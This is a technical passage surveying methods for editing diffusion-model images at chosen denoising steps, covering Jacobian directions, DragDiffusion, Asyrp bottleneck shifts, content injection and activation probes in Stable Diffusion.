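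The tool for this is the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each bottleneck feature changes when each entry of $x_t$ changes slightly. A small change $v$ in $x_t$ changes $h_t$ by $Jv$. Among all vectors $v$ of length 1, the first singular vector of $J$ makes $Jv$ as large as possible. The second does so among the vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. These are the changes to the noisy image that affect the bottleneck most. (Strictly, they are the right singular vectors.)

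The whole edit takes five steps:

1. Run DDIM inversion on a photograph to find its $x_T$.
2. Run the ordinary sampler from $x_T$ down to the chosen step $t$.
3. Compute the leading singular vectors of $J$ at $x_t$.
4. Move $x_t$ once along one of these vectors.
5. Finish sampling from the changed $x_t$ with no further edits.

For the 256-pixel face model described earlier, $J$ would have 6.4 billion entries, so computing it in full is impractical. Park and colleagues used an iterative method that finds only the leading vectors. On one graphics card, it took three to four minutes to find 50 vectors and about ten seconds to find three.

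In the fourth step they could simply add a multiple of $v$ to $x_t$, but this sometimes gave noisy images. Instead they used a formula that they call x-space guidance:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v,\,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change that $v$ causes in the predicted noise, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. The results are semantically similar to those from direct addition but have fewer artefacts. The benefit is clearest at $0.6T$. Park and colleagues say they do not understand why the formula helps.

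They also tested whether the choice of direction matters by moving $x_t$ along a random vector, which badly distorted the picture. When they projected the random vector onto the space spanned by their singular vectors before using it, the edit produced meaningful changes, such as a new pose, without the distortion.

### What changed at different steps

In models trained on faces and animals, edits at $T$ changed coarse properties such as age and species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed finer ones such as nose colour and facial expression. The method finds directions without labels, and Park and colleagues named them by looking at the edited images.

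As denoising proceeded from $T$, the directions' strength also shifted from low spatial frequencies toward high ones. This fits the Gaussian account, in which finer patterns emerge as the noise falls.

These results show what kind of edit is available at each step, but they do not isolate the effect of timing. The edits at $T$ and $0.6T$ also differed in direction and strength, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.5 to 4.

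On the linear schedule that these models use, the noise level is about 25 at $0.8T$ and still about 6 at $0.6T$. So even the "fine" edits were made long before the clean-up stage, and the experiments leave most of the low-noise part of the run untested.

Stable Diffusion was harder to edit. Some directions caused abrupt changes as the strength increased, and edits at $T$ caused drastic, unpredictable changes, except in landscapes without a main object, which could be edited at any step. Park and colleagues edited the other pictures at $0.7T$ and $0.6T$, which are noise levels of about 3.3 and 2.3 on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. They could also supply a prompt when computing the directions, without using it in the inversion or the sampling. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made an animal more like a lion.

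The abrupt changes may occur because several different scenes are still possible at $T$. In this model, $T$ is a noise level of about 14.6, just above the range where Li and Chen found that the same version of Stable Diffusion determines much of the background. A slightly larger edit at $T$ could therefore produce a different scene. A model trained only on faces has fewer possible scenes. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

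Some edits failed for other reasons. A direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, probably because the training set has few bearded women. Prompts describing a pose sometimes changed the subject's identity, and turning a giraffe into a tiger failed because the shapes are too different. The directions amplify or weaken what the network already detects in $x_t$, so they cannot change the image's original form very much.

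### Why the middle of the run is easier to edit

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise reason for avoiding both ends of the denoising process. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also edited $x_t$ once along a singular vector, but they used the Jacobian of the predicted clean image $P_t$ instead of the bottleneck features. Their method therefore doesn't depend on the U-Net's bottleneck, and they tested the properties it relies on in transformers as well as a U-Net.

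Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted how many independent directions had a substantial effect on $P_t$. Between $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.7$, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the count was less than a tenth of the number of entries in the image. Near either end of the scale, it was close to the number of entries. When fewer directions have a substantial effect, each is more likely to correspond to something a viewer would notice. At $t = 0.7$ the response of $P_t$ was also close to linear, so doubling the edit roughly doubled its effect. They made their edits between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.7$.

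The Gaussian solution explains the measurements at the nearly clean end. There $P_t$ passes on almost any change to $x_t$, even in the finest texture, so thousands of unimportant directions count as much as the important ones. The same solution predicts few directions at the noisy end, which doesn't match the measurements, possibly because the formula for $P_t$ divides by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. This divisor is tiny near $T$, so the division greatly magnifies small errors in the network's prediction.

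Having only a few directions also makes local edits practical. To change only the eyes, for example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues find a direction that affects the eyes and subtract the part that would change the rest of the face.

In *GeoEdit*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue against computing directions near $t = 0$, where the directions mostly control texture. They add that Jacobians take a lot of computation and go out of date as the image changes, so making an edit in many small moves means recomputing them repeatedly.

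Their alternative begins with small random changes to $x_T$. They run each changed version through the sampler and find the main directions in which the finished images differ. Then they move the finished image a short way along one of these directions, add a little noise, denoise it and repeat. Each repetition resembles a short run of SDEdit and removes artefacts before they build up. The user sets the strength of the edit by choosing the number of repetitions, and does not have to restart from pure noise.

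This is a better use of $x_T$ than adding a smile vector to it. The sampler removes most of each random change, and the differences that remain in the finished images give a much cleaner set of directions than the raw differences in $x_T$.

### Dragging a point at steps 20, 35 and 50

The clearest numbers on the choice of step come from *DragDiffusion* (Shi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which uses a different kind of edit. A user clicks on a point in a photograph, such as the tip of a cat's ear, and drags it to a new position. The method inverts the photograph to one chosen step and optimises $x_t$ there. Each iteration takes the U-Net features around the point, adjusts $x_t$ so that the same features appear slightly closer to the target, and then locates the point again. After up to 80 iterations, the method finishes the sampling run.

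Shi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 sampling steps, where step 50 is pure noise and step 0 is the finished image. They tried editing at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The image stayed closest to the original when edited at the least noisy steps, but the points moved most accurately between steps 30 and 40, so they chose step 35 as the default.

Raza and Subhan (2026), in *Reproducing Drag Diffusion*, repeated the test with the released code and benchmark. Mean distance measures how far the dragged points ended up from their targets. Image fidelity is 1 minus the LPIPS difference from the original picture. (They call step 20 early and step 50 late, the reverse of the usage here.)

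| Step edited | Approximate noise level | Mean distance (lower is better) | Image fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 40.90 | 0.8911 |
| 35 | 3.3 | 34.90 | 0.8466 |
| 50 | 14 | 49.30 | 0.7666 |

The noise levels are calculated from Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. Step 35 is $0.7T$, one of the two steps that Park and colleagues chose for Stable Diffusion with a quite different method.

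Part of the higher fidelity at step 20 comes from objects that did not move, since an edit that did nothing would score a perfect 1. Step 50 is worse on both measures. $x_t$ is almost entirely noise at that step, so the features probably give little indication of where the cat's ear is, and changes to $x_t$ can affect the entire picture.

The differences in distance are probably real. Elsewhere in the paper, Raza and Subhan report several results for step 35 with the same stated settings, and the mean distances range only from 34.1 to 35.1. The fidelity scores for those settings are less stable, ranging from 0.847 to 0.882, a spread nearly as large as the gap between steps 20 and 35.

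Accuracy also depends on DragDiffusion's brief fine-tuning of the model on the photograph before editing. Without it, the mean distance at step 35 rose to 55.7, worse than editing pure noise with fine-tuning. Raza and Subhan also tried optimising steps 30, 35 and 40 together. This took 2.7 times as long and was slightly less accurate, with a mean distance of 36.3 against 35.1. These steps are close together, so the result is little evidence about combining a very early edit with a late one.

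### Choosing a step

These results suggest making an edit after the run has fixed as much as possible of what should stay the same, but before it has fixed the property that should change. To change someone's expression, for example, it makes sense to wait until the run has fixed the pose and background.

Editing the noisy image is harder when the user wants to change a property that forms early in the run but keep details that form later. For example, moving a cat's head changes the layout, which forms before the markings the user wants to keep. As it finishes the run, DragDiffusion replaces some of the edited image's features in the self-attention layers with those of the original photograph, so the sampler can redraw the cat in its new position with the same markings.

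For Stable Diffusion, $0.7T$ is a reasonable starting point for changing shape or position. For SDEdit, Meng and colleagues suggest starting with $t_0$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and asking the user whether the result should be more faithful or more realistic, with each answer halving the remaining range. They found that one value usually works for all reasonable guides in the same task, so the search doesn't need to be repeated for every picture.

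The finished image usually shows which way to adjust:

| What the image shows | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Painted strokes still look flat, or a pasted patch keeps its outline | SDEdit added too little noise | A higher $t_0$ |
| A dragged object stays where it was, or only its texture changes | The edit came too late | An earlier step |
| A stronger edit adds grain or smears, but the intended change does not grow | The edit came too late | An earlier step at lower strength |
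| The subject becomes a different person, or the background changes | The edit came too early | A later step, or a mask |
| A slight increase in strength produces a completely different scene | The edit came just before a choice between alternatives | A later step |

For some edits, no single step works well. Park and colleagues point out that a sweeping change to a Stable Diffusion image would have to happen near $T$, where their edits are unstable. Another option is to spread the edit over the whole run and set its strength at each step. To transfer an artistic style, *TRACE* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the predicted clean image at every step. It adds noise to that image several times, measures how much the network's predictions vary, and makes a stronger adjustment where the variation is large.

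## Editing the bottleneck features of a U-Net

Edits inside the network usually cover many steps too. Kwon and colleagues add a learned shift to the U-Net's bottleneck features at every step from $T$ down to a chosen stopping point, then finish the run normally. They call the method the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, because the shift is applied to only one part of each update. They also give a rule for choosing the stopping point, and later methods borrow parts of that rule.

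### Shifting one half of the update

With $\Delta h_t$ for the shift, the Asyrp update is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)$ is the noise prediction after adding $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck features. The network runs twice on the same $x_t$, once with the shift and once without. The shifted prediction gives the predicted clean image $P_t$, and the ordinary one gives the noise that the sampler adds back.

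In the earlier example, a pixel with a value of 0.1 had predicted noise of −0.25 and a next value of 0.25. If $\Delta h_t$ changes the noise prediction to −0.35, the pixel's predicted final value rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and Asyrp raises the next value to 0.36. Using the new prediction in both halves of the update would raise the next value to only 0.30, because the two changes partly cancel.

### Training the shift

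The user describes an edit with two short texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". CLIP turns texts and images into vectors in the same space, so the difference between the two text vectors, $\Delta T$, is a direction for smiling. The difference between CLIP's vectors for the edited and unedited $P_t$ is $\Delta I$. The training loss is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}\right) + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big|$$

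The first term is smallest when the picture changes in the same direction as the text. The second penalises any change to the pixels. For a smile, the first term has a weight of 0.8 and the second about 2.7. Kwon and colleagues lower the second weight when the texts are further apart, so that a large change is penalised less.

Optimising a separate $\Delta h_t$ for every step took many iterations and carefully tuned learning rates. "Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space" therefore trained a small network, $f_t$, that takes $h_t$ and the timestep and outputs $\Delta h_t$. It has two 1 × 1 convolutions with 512 channels. These mix the channels at each position without using the neighbouring positions, so $f_t$ applies the same function everywhere in the bottleneck map. Training on 1,000 images with 40 denoising steps took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, and the diffusion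 model stayed frozen.

The resulting shifts behave similarly to directions in a GAN's latent space. A shift optimised to add a smile to one face also adds one to other faces, whereas a shift optimised directly on the predicted noise distorts them. Doubling the shift strengthens the smile, and reversing it has the opposite effect, although $f_t$ was not trained on reversed shifts. Adding the shifts for two attributes changes both. For familiar attributes, a single shift averaged over images and steps gives similar results.

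Kwon and colleagues also trained $f_t$ on other layers of the U-Net. Editing the first six layers hardly changed the image. Editing the layers on either side of the bottleneck produced the intended change but was hard to tune, and editing most later layers caused severe artefacts.

### How much of a two-sided shift survives

Kwon and colleagues justify the asymmetry with a theorem. If a shift $\Delta\epsilon_t$ in the predicted noise enters both halves, the next noisy image changes by

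$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon_t$$

where $\beta_t = 1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ is the variance of the noise that training adds at step $t$. They call this change negligible because $\beta_t$ is small.

The proof's conclusion holds for a single small step. Halfway through the linear schedule, $\beta_t$ is 0.01 and $1-\alpha_t$ is 0.92, so the coefficient is $(0.9539-0.9592)/0.9950$, or about −0.005. Under Asyrp it is −0.96. But the largest $\beta_t$ suggested in the proof is 0.001, and after a thousand steps of that size the clean image would still have a weight of about 0.6 at $T$. A schedule that ends in nearly pure noise needs larger values, and the linear schedule goes up to 0.02.

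Practical samplers also take longer steps. The table gives the coefficient, calculated from the linear schedule, for steps of different lengths from $t = 500$.

| Steps in the full run | Next timestep | Shift in both halves | Shift in $P_t$ only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499 | −0.005 | −0.96 | 184 |
| 40 | 475 | −0.14 | −1.09 | 8 |
| 10 | 400 | −0.62 | −1.51 | 2.5 |

In a 40-step run, a shift in both halves has about 26 times as much effect per step as in a 1,000-step run.

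Long runs do not make the effect disappear either, because many small changes add up. In the rescaled image, each two-sided shift of size $\delta$ contributes $\delta$ times the drop in noise level. The total over a window therefore depends on where the window starts and ends and hardly at all on the number of steps in between. The sampler then shrinks each contribution by the multiplier from the Gaussian solution. Adding them all up, a component with variance $\lambda$ moves by

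$$\delta\left[\operatorname{arsinh}\frac{\sigma_{\text{start}}}{\sqrt\lambda}-\operatorname{arsinh}\frac{\sigma_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt\lambda}\right]$$

in units of its own spread. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and that the shift lasts from $T$ to $t = 500$. The coarse component from the earlier examples ($\lambda = 100$) then moves by 0.31 spreads, which is far from negligible.

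Kwon and colleagues used random noise as the shift, which may explain why they saw no change when they shifted both halves. If the noise differs from step to step, its contributions mostly cancel, and in this example the total would be about 20 times smaller than for a constant shift. The sampler also removes most of any random change. By contrast, a learned $\Delta h_t$ pushes towards the same attribute at every step.

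Haas and colleagues add their shifts to both halves of the update and still get clear edits of pose, age and expression. They found that Asyrp only amplifies an edit, and that rescaling the direction gives very similar results. Without Asyrp, each step needs one network run instead of two. They mostly used the random sampler, for which the two-sided coefficient halfway through the schedule is about −0.010, twice the DDIM value.

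The schedule helps explain why rescaling works so well. In a 1,000-step DDIM run, Asyrp's advantage over a two-sided shift rises only from about 100-fold at $T$ to about 180-fold at $t = 513$, where the editing window for a smile ends. Over that range, Asyrp is therefore close to a stronger two-sided shift.

Asyrp's total effect depends on the number of denoising steps. Each step moves the rescaled image by $\sigma_t\,\Delta\epsilon_t$ however short the step is, so a run with 25 times as many steps makes 25 times as many of these moves. Kwon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying a shift trained with 40 steps by 40/1,000 when they use it in a 1,000-step run.

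### When to stop editing

Kwon and colleagues decide when to stop editing by measuring the LPIPS difference between the original image $x$ and $P_t$ in an unedited run. This difference falls as the picture takes shape, and they stop editing when it reaches about 0.33, because $P_t$ then has nearly all the visible attributes of $x$. A shorter editing window changes the picture too little, and a much longer one causes unnecessary changes and degrades the picture.

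Edits that change more of the picture need a longer window. The rule estimates the size of the change from the CLIP cosine similarity between the two texts. It sets the threshold to 0.33 times that similarity, so less similar texts get a lower threshold. The noise levels in this table assume the linear schedule.

| Edit | Text similarity | LPIPS threshold | Last edited step | Noise level there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
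| Face to smiling face | 0.899 | 0.30 | 513 | 3.7 |
| Human to Pixar-style painting | 0.667 | 0.22 | 446 | 2.6 |
| Photo to Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 0.15 | 321 | 1.4 |
| Church to Gothic church | 0.912 | 0.30 | 371 | 1.8 |

The smile and Gothic church edits have almost the same threshold, but the editing window for the church is 142 steps longer. Copying a step number from a face model to a church model would therefore cut the edit short. The LPIPS rule adjusts the window to the model, although Kwon and colleagues chose the value 0.33 by looking at results. They average the LPIPS curves over 100 images per dataset, so the window is the same for every image in a dataset.

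The rule measures how much of an unedited picture is not yet determined, so it is at best an indirect measure of how much a shift at a given step can change. Two texts can also be far apart in CLIP's space for reasons unrelated to how early the edit has to begin.

A second threshold determines when to start adding fresh noise. DDIM tends to leave some grain in the picture, and switching to the random sampler near the end removes it. This threshold applies to the LPIPS distance between $x$ and the noisy image $x_t$, which measures how much noise remains. The switch happens when the distance has fallen to 1.2, at $t = 167$ for the face model. Results are much less sensitive to this threshold than to the first, unless it is set very high.

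Under the Gaussian solution, switching to the random sampler at $t = 167$ (a noise level of about 0.6) preserves more than 99% of the coarse component but only about 3% of the fine one. The sampler thus redraws the finest texture without changing the edit. Skipping this phase is probably better for someone who needs to keep the exact weave of a fabric from the original photograph.

### Adding a smile to a photograph

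With the trained $f_t$ for smiling and a 1,000-step run, the whole edit goes as follows:

1. Run DDIM inversion on the photograph to find its $x_T$.
2. At each step from 1,000 to 513, run the network on $x_t$ and read off $h_t$ and the ordinary noise prediction.
3. Feed $h_t$ to $f_t$, multiply the output by 0.04 and by the desired strength, and add it to $h_t$.
4. Run the network again with the changed features, use the new prediction for $P_t$ and the ordinary one for $D_t$, and combine them into the next noisy image.
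5. From 512 to 167, use the ordinary DDIM update.
6. Below 167, use the random sampler.

The window covers almost half the steps, so the edited run needs about 1,490 network evaluations instead of 1,000. Of the stages Choi and colleagues described, the shifts cover the coarse stage and the first part of the content stage, and the fresh noise comes entirely in the clean-up stage.

### Comparisons with other methods

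Kwon and colleagues compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method that fine-tunes the entire diffusion model for each attribute. They asked 80 people to choose between the two methods' results on 40 sets of images.

| Images | Better quality | More natural attribute change | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smiling or sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces, Pixar or Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
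| Churches | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

The figures are the shares of people who preferred Asyrp. It won every comparison, but by the widest margin on the attributes for which Kwon and colleagues had to train DiffusionCLIP themselves because no official model existed. Asyrp's images had also gone through the final phase of fresh noise, which improves images even without an edit, so the quality votes reflect more than the bottleneck shift.

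DiffusionCLIP was better than Asyrp at changing the style of a whole picture. Kwon and colleagues say that Asyrp mostly edits attributes of the main object and seldom changes overall style or peripheral objects. This is probably because the skip connections carry much of the colour and background.

Asyrp may also change more of a face than a smile requires. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models*, tested smile edits on 500 faces. They used a face-recognition network to measure how well each person's identity was preserved, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Asyrp scored 0.49, the method of Haas and colleagues 0.72 and their own method 0.86. The LPIPS differences from the original were 0.217, 0.042 and 0.029, respectively. Neither measure records how much the person smiled, so a weaker edit would also score better. Li, Song and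 colleagues repeat the claim that a shift in both halves leaves the output unchanged, but their own comparison counts against it, since Haas and colleagues shift both halves.

### Directions from principal components

Training $f_t$ requires a text description of the edit, so Haas and colleagues looked for directions that don't need one. They generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck features at every step and ran a principal component analysis separately for each step. The first principal component is the direction along which the features vary most across faces, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation. To make an edit, they add each step's first component to the features at that step, or do the same with the second.

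Several of these directions controlled pose, gender, age or smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer ones degraded it. In models trained on images of churches and bedrooms, the components had effects that were harder to interpret, probably because those images are less consistently aligned than portraits.

Editing along the principal components mostly changed the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues computed the directions in $h_t$ that most affect the predicted noise for one image. They used the singular vectors of a Jacobian, as Park and colleagues did for $x_t$. These directions opened or closed the eyes and mouth, and had similar effects on other faces.

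They also built directions from labelled examples, and these show how easily attributes become mixed. Adding glasses to 100 faces changed CLIP's score for glasses by 0.32, but changed the score for age by 0.68 and for gender by 0.66. In the training photographs glasses presumably go with older men. If $v_1$ is the direction for glasses and $v_2$ the one for age, the remedy is to subtract the part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$:

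$$v = v_1 - \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

With the other attributes removed in this way, the change in glasses was 0.38, while the changes in age and gender fell to 0.13 and 0.07. The correction was imperfect because the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

### Injecting one image's content into another

A much larger edit brings in bottleneck features from a different picture. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2023) run the sampler from the $x_T$ of an original photograph and insert the bottleneck features of a second photograph, the content image, during sampling with the asymmetric update. Replacing the original's features completely put the person from the content image into the original's colours and background, but badly distorted the picture.

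They traced the distortion to the skip connections. In an ordinary run, the length of the bottleneck vector correlates with the length of the skip features that the U-Net joins to it, especially near $T$. Features from another image break this correlation. They therefore rescaled the content features to the length of the original's, then rotated the original's features a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards them. This rotation, called spherical interpolation, leaves the length unchanged.

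On 5,000 pairs of faces, this method gave an FID of 32.1, against 36.9 for an ordinary weighted average and 49.9 for adding the two sets of features. A further correction adjusts $x_t$ so that the unmodified network predicts nearly the same clean image as the network with injected features. This restores some of the original's make-up and hair colour.

Fifty people then judged which photograph each attribute had come from:

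| Attribute | From the content image | From the original |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% | 6% |
| Jaw line | 75% | 25% |
| Nose | 72% | 28% |
| Expression | 63% | 37% |
| Make-up | 9% | 91% |
| Skin colour | 6% | 94% |
| Hair colour | 4% | 96% |

The bottleneck features mostly carried shape, and the original image kept its colours. For churches, the features carried the rough shape of the building, and for bedrooms, the layout of the room. This fits Asyrp's difficulty with overall style.

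Jeong and colleagues inject features from $T$ to $t = 400$ and add fresh noise below 200. Other stopping points preserved either less of the content image's identity or less of the original's style, and 400 gave the best image quality. They set $\gamma$ to 0.6 because higher values degraded the picture without bringing the face closer to the content image. Higher values add little because the injection is repeated. If each step passed its mixed features on intact, five injections at 0.6 would leave only 1% of the original's features ($0.4^5$).

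They also varied the timing while keeping the total amount of injection fixed. When $\gamma$ fell from 0.2 to 0 during the run, the pictures looked more realistic but matched the content image less well. When it rose from 0 to 0.2, they matched it better but had more artefacts. This is probably because the skip connections keep bringing back the original image's features, which dilute content injected early and, by the late steps, contain details that conflict with the new content. The evidence is a handful of example images, but they compare early and late edits fairly cleanly.

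The method's masks can select regions only roughly because the bottleneck grid is 8 × 8. Injecting content from images unlike the training data gave meaningless results, although paintings worked well as original images.

In a pilot with Stable Diffusion 2, the effects were similar but less clear. Injecting into the prediction with the prompt or into both predictions worked, but injecting only into the prediction without the prompt gave poor results. The guidance formula may explain why. At guidance scale $s$, a shift of $\delta$ in the prediction without the prompt changes the combined prediction by $(1-s)\,\delta$. At the pilot's guidance scale of 9, this change is $-8\delta$, which is eight times as large as the original shift and in the opposite direction.

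### Windows in recent methods

Some newer methods for editing h-space start at a timestep below $T$. *FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the identity of a face while preserving age, gender and pose, so that someone can share a photograph without revealing who is in it. It optimises a new shift for each photograph, starts the run at $t = 600$, and applies the shift only down to $t = 400$.

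| Method | Edited steps | Noise levels | Fresh noise below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp, smile | 1,000 to 513 | 157 to 3.7 | 167 |
| Content injection | 1,000 to 400 | 157 to 2.0 | 200 |
| FLUID | 600 to 400 | 6.1 to 2.0 | 200 |

The noise levels again assume the linear schedule. FLUID's window lies entirely within the content stage. FLUID bases this choice partly on the stages found by Choi and colleagues, and partly on earlier work that placed the point where attributes become separable near $t = 500$. The window is meant to avoid disturbing the coarse structure that forms at higher timesteps, which makes sense for an edit that has to preserve pose.

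They also varied the number of denoising steps. When the number rose from 8 to 24, the identity distance from the original fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and pose preservation improved from 0.61 to 0.68. Part of the stronger identity change at 8 steps may come from the larger inversion error of a short run. They settled on 16 steps. If these are evenly spaced, only about five fall in the editing window.

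In *RemEdit*, Adhikarla and Davison treat h-space as a curved surface and train a network to move along it instead of in a straight line. Their edits take 3.1 seconds with 40 steps, compared with 65.4 seconds for Asyrp with 1,000. Most of the speedup comes from using fewer steps. Kwon and colleagues needed only 1.5 seconds for a 40-step run, though at lower image quality. In Adhikarla and Davison's tests, the straight-line version was also faster than the curved one.

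They also measured how well the model rebuilds a photograph after inverting it only part of the way to noise. With 40 steps in each direction, the LPIPS error was 0.091 when inversion stopped at $t = 300$, 0.100 at 450 and 0.120 at 600. They write that deeper inversion is important for accurate reconstruction, but in their measurements it increased the error at every combination of step counts they tried. A shallow inversion preserves more of the photograph but rules out early edits. A run that starts at $t = 300$ begins long after the steps at which Asyrp edits a smile.

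## Moving objects and changing style at early, middle and late steps

Most of the edits so far are meant to give people a different picture. Researchers also use edits to find out when a given property becomes fixed during a run. They change an interpretable feature and check whether the finished picture changes accordingly. Two studies do this in detail, both with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chen and colleagues, whose probes find the main object in the network's activations, changed those activations to move the object. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tried to move objects and to change the picture's style, testing each at early, middle and late steps.

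### Reading depth and the main object

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with 15 denoising steps, each from its own prompt and starting noise. They removed corrupted and offensive pictures and those with no depth, such as black-and-white comics. That left 246 pictures for training the probes and 371 for testing them. They labeled the pictures with two existing vision models, one that outlines the most eye-catching object and one that estimates how near each pixel is to the viewer.

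Each probe computes weighted sums of the channels at one position of a feature map. The main-object probe computes two, a score for "object" and a score for "background", and picks the higher. The depth probe computes only one. The weights are the same at every position, so a probe has no direct way to learn that objects tend to be in the middle of a picture. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, or 240 probes per property.

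Their overlap score for the outlines is the Dice coefficient. For a predicted area $A$ and a labelled area $B$, it is

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

For depth they used the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Activations from | Step | Main object (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
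| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best probe) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Steps are numbered from the noisy end, so step 15 is the last. The probes improve quickly over the first five steps and hardly at all after that. In some examples they outline the object at step 2, when the decoded picture still looks like noise. For one picture of a hotel room, the probes recover the layout by step 5, while the depth-estimating model fails on the partly denoised picture until step 11.

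Layout also appears early in newer models. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) visualises the internal features of Stable Diffusion 2 and two versions of the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5. In all three models, the main objects and their arrangement are visible 20% to 30% of the way through the run.

### Changing activations until the probe reads a moved object

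To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues reran each picture with the same prompt and starting noise and changed the activations along the way:

1. Take the outline of the main object and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and 90 to 120 pixels vertically.
2. Run the network up to a chosen self-attention layer and pause it there.
3. Apply that layer's probe and compute the error between its reading and the shifted outline.
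4. Adjust the activations to reduce the error, and repeat until the probe reads the object in its new place.
5. Put the changed activations back and let the network continue.

The fourth step uses the gradient

$$g = \frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(a),\,d'\big)}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations, $p$ the probe, $d'$ the shifted outline and $\mathcal{L}$ the error. Ordinary training would change the probe's weights to reduce the error. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. Because the probe is linear, this roughly amounts to adding an "object" direction at positions inside the new outline and subtracting it at positions outside.

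For the main object, they edited the self-attention layers in the expanding half of the U-Net during the first five steps. For depth, they edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. They chose these numbers after a preliminary test in which editing more steps made almost no further difference. If the 15 steps are evenly spaced on Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the first five cover noise levels from about 14.6 down to 3.5, and the first three cover levels from about 14.6 down to 6.6.

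Five random shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits of each kind. The shifted outline had a median Dice overlap of 0.69 with the object in the new picture, compared with 0.46 in the original picture. The median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63, not far above the probes' own error of 0.53 at step 5.

The baseline of 0.46 is high because the objects are large. A square 326 pixels wide, moved 105 pixels both across and down, still covers 46% of its old position. If position were the only source of error, a score of 0.69 would mean that such a square had moved about half the way, stopping about 55 pixels short of its target in each direction. The objects probably moved further, because changes of shape and mistakes by the outlining model also lower the score.

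This baseline shows what happens with no edit, not with a random edit of the same size. A random edit might well move the object too, but there is no reason to expect the object to move towards the target.

Chen and colleagues also edited the depth map to include a second object. The object appeared in the picture at the matching place, and when they set it further away, it often looked blurred or smaller. (They had also shrunk it in the edited map to keep the perspective right.)

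The evidence that late edits fail is much weaker, because Chen and colleagues report no scores for edits made only at late steps. Their preliminary test extended an edit that had already worked to later steps, so there was little left to change.

### A dictionary of visual features

Tinaz and colleagues did compare separate parts of the run. They used sparse autoencoders instead of probes, so they did not have to choose in advance which properties to look for. Their autoencoders work on the change that one transformer block of the U-Net makes to the feature map. At a single position, this change is a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites it as

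$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 10 or 20 largest of the 5,120 values in $z$. Each value is the strength of one feature, which Tinaz and colleagues call a concept. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $f_c$, is the direction that the concept adds to the activations.

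They ran Stable Diffusion with 50 DDIM steps on 200,000 prompts. For the bottleneck and one block on either side of it, they trained separate autoencoders at $t = 1.0$ (pure noise), $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.0$ (the finished picture). Because each step has its own autoencoder, concept 1722 at one step has no particular connection to concept 1722 at another. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead trains a single dictionary for all blocks and steps.

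The autoencoder's concepts have no names, so Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to name and outline the objects in each one. They then compared each outline with the area where a concept was active, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU was above 0.5, they added the object's name to the concept's entry in a dictionary. One entry lists "grass", "lawn", "field" and "golf course".

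### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues use the dictionary to predict where an object will appear before the picture exists. At each position, they look up the most active concepts and average the word vectors of the objects listed in those concepts' dictionary entries. A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. To find a church, they mark every position where the average is close enough to the vector for "church".

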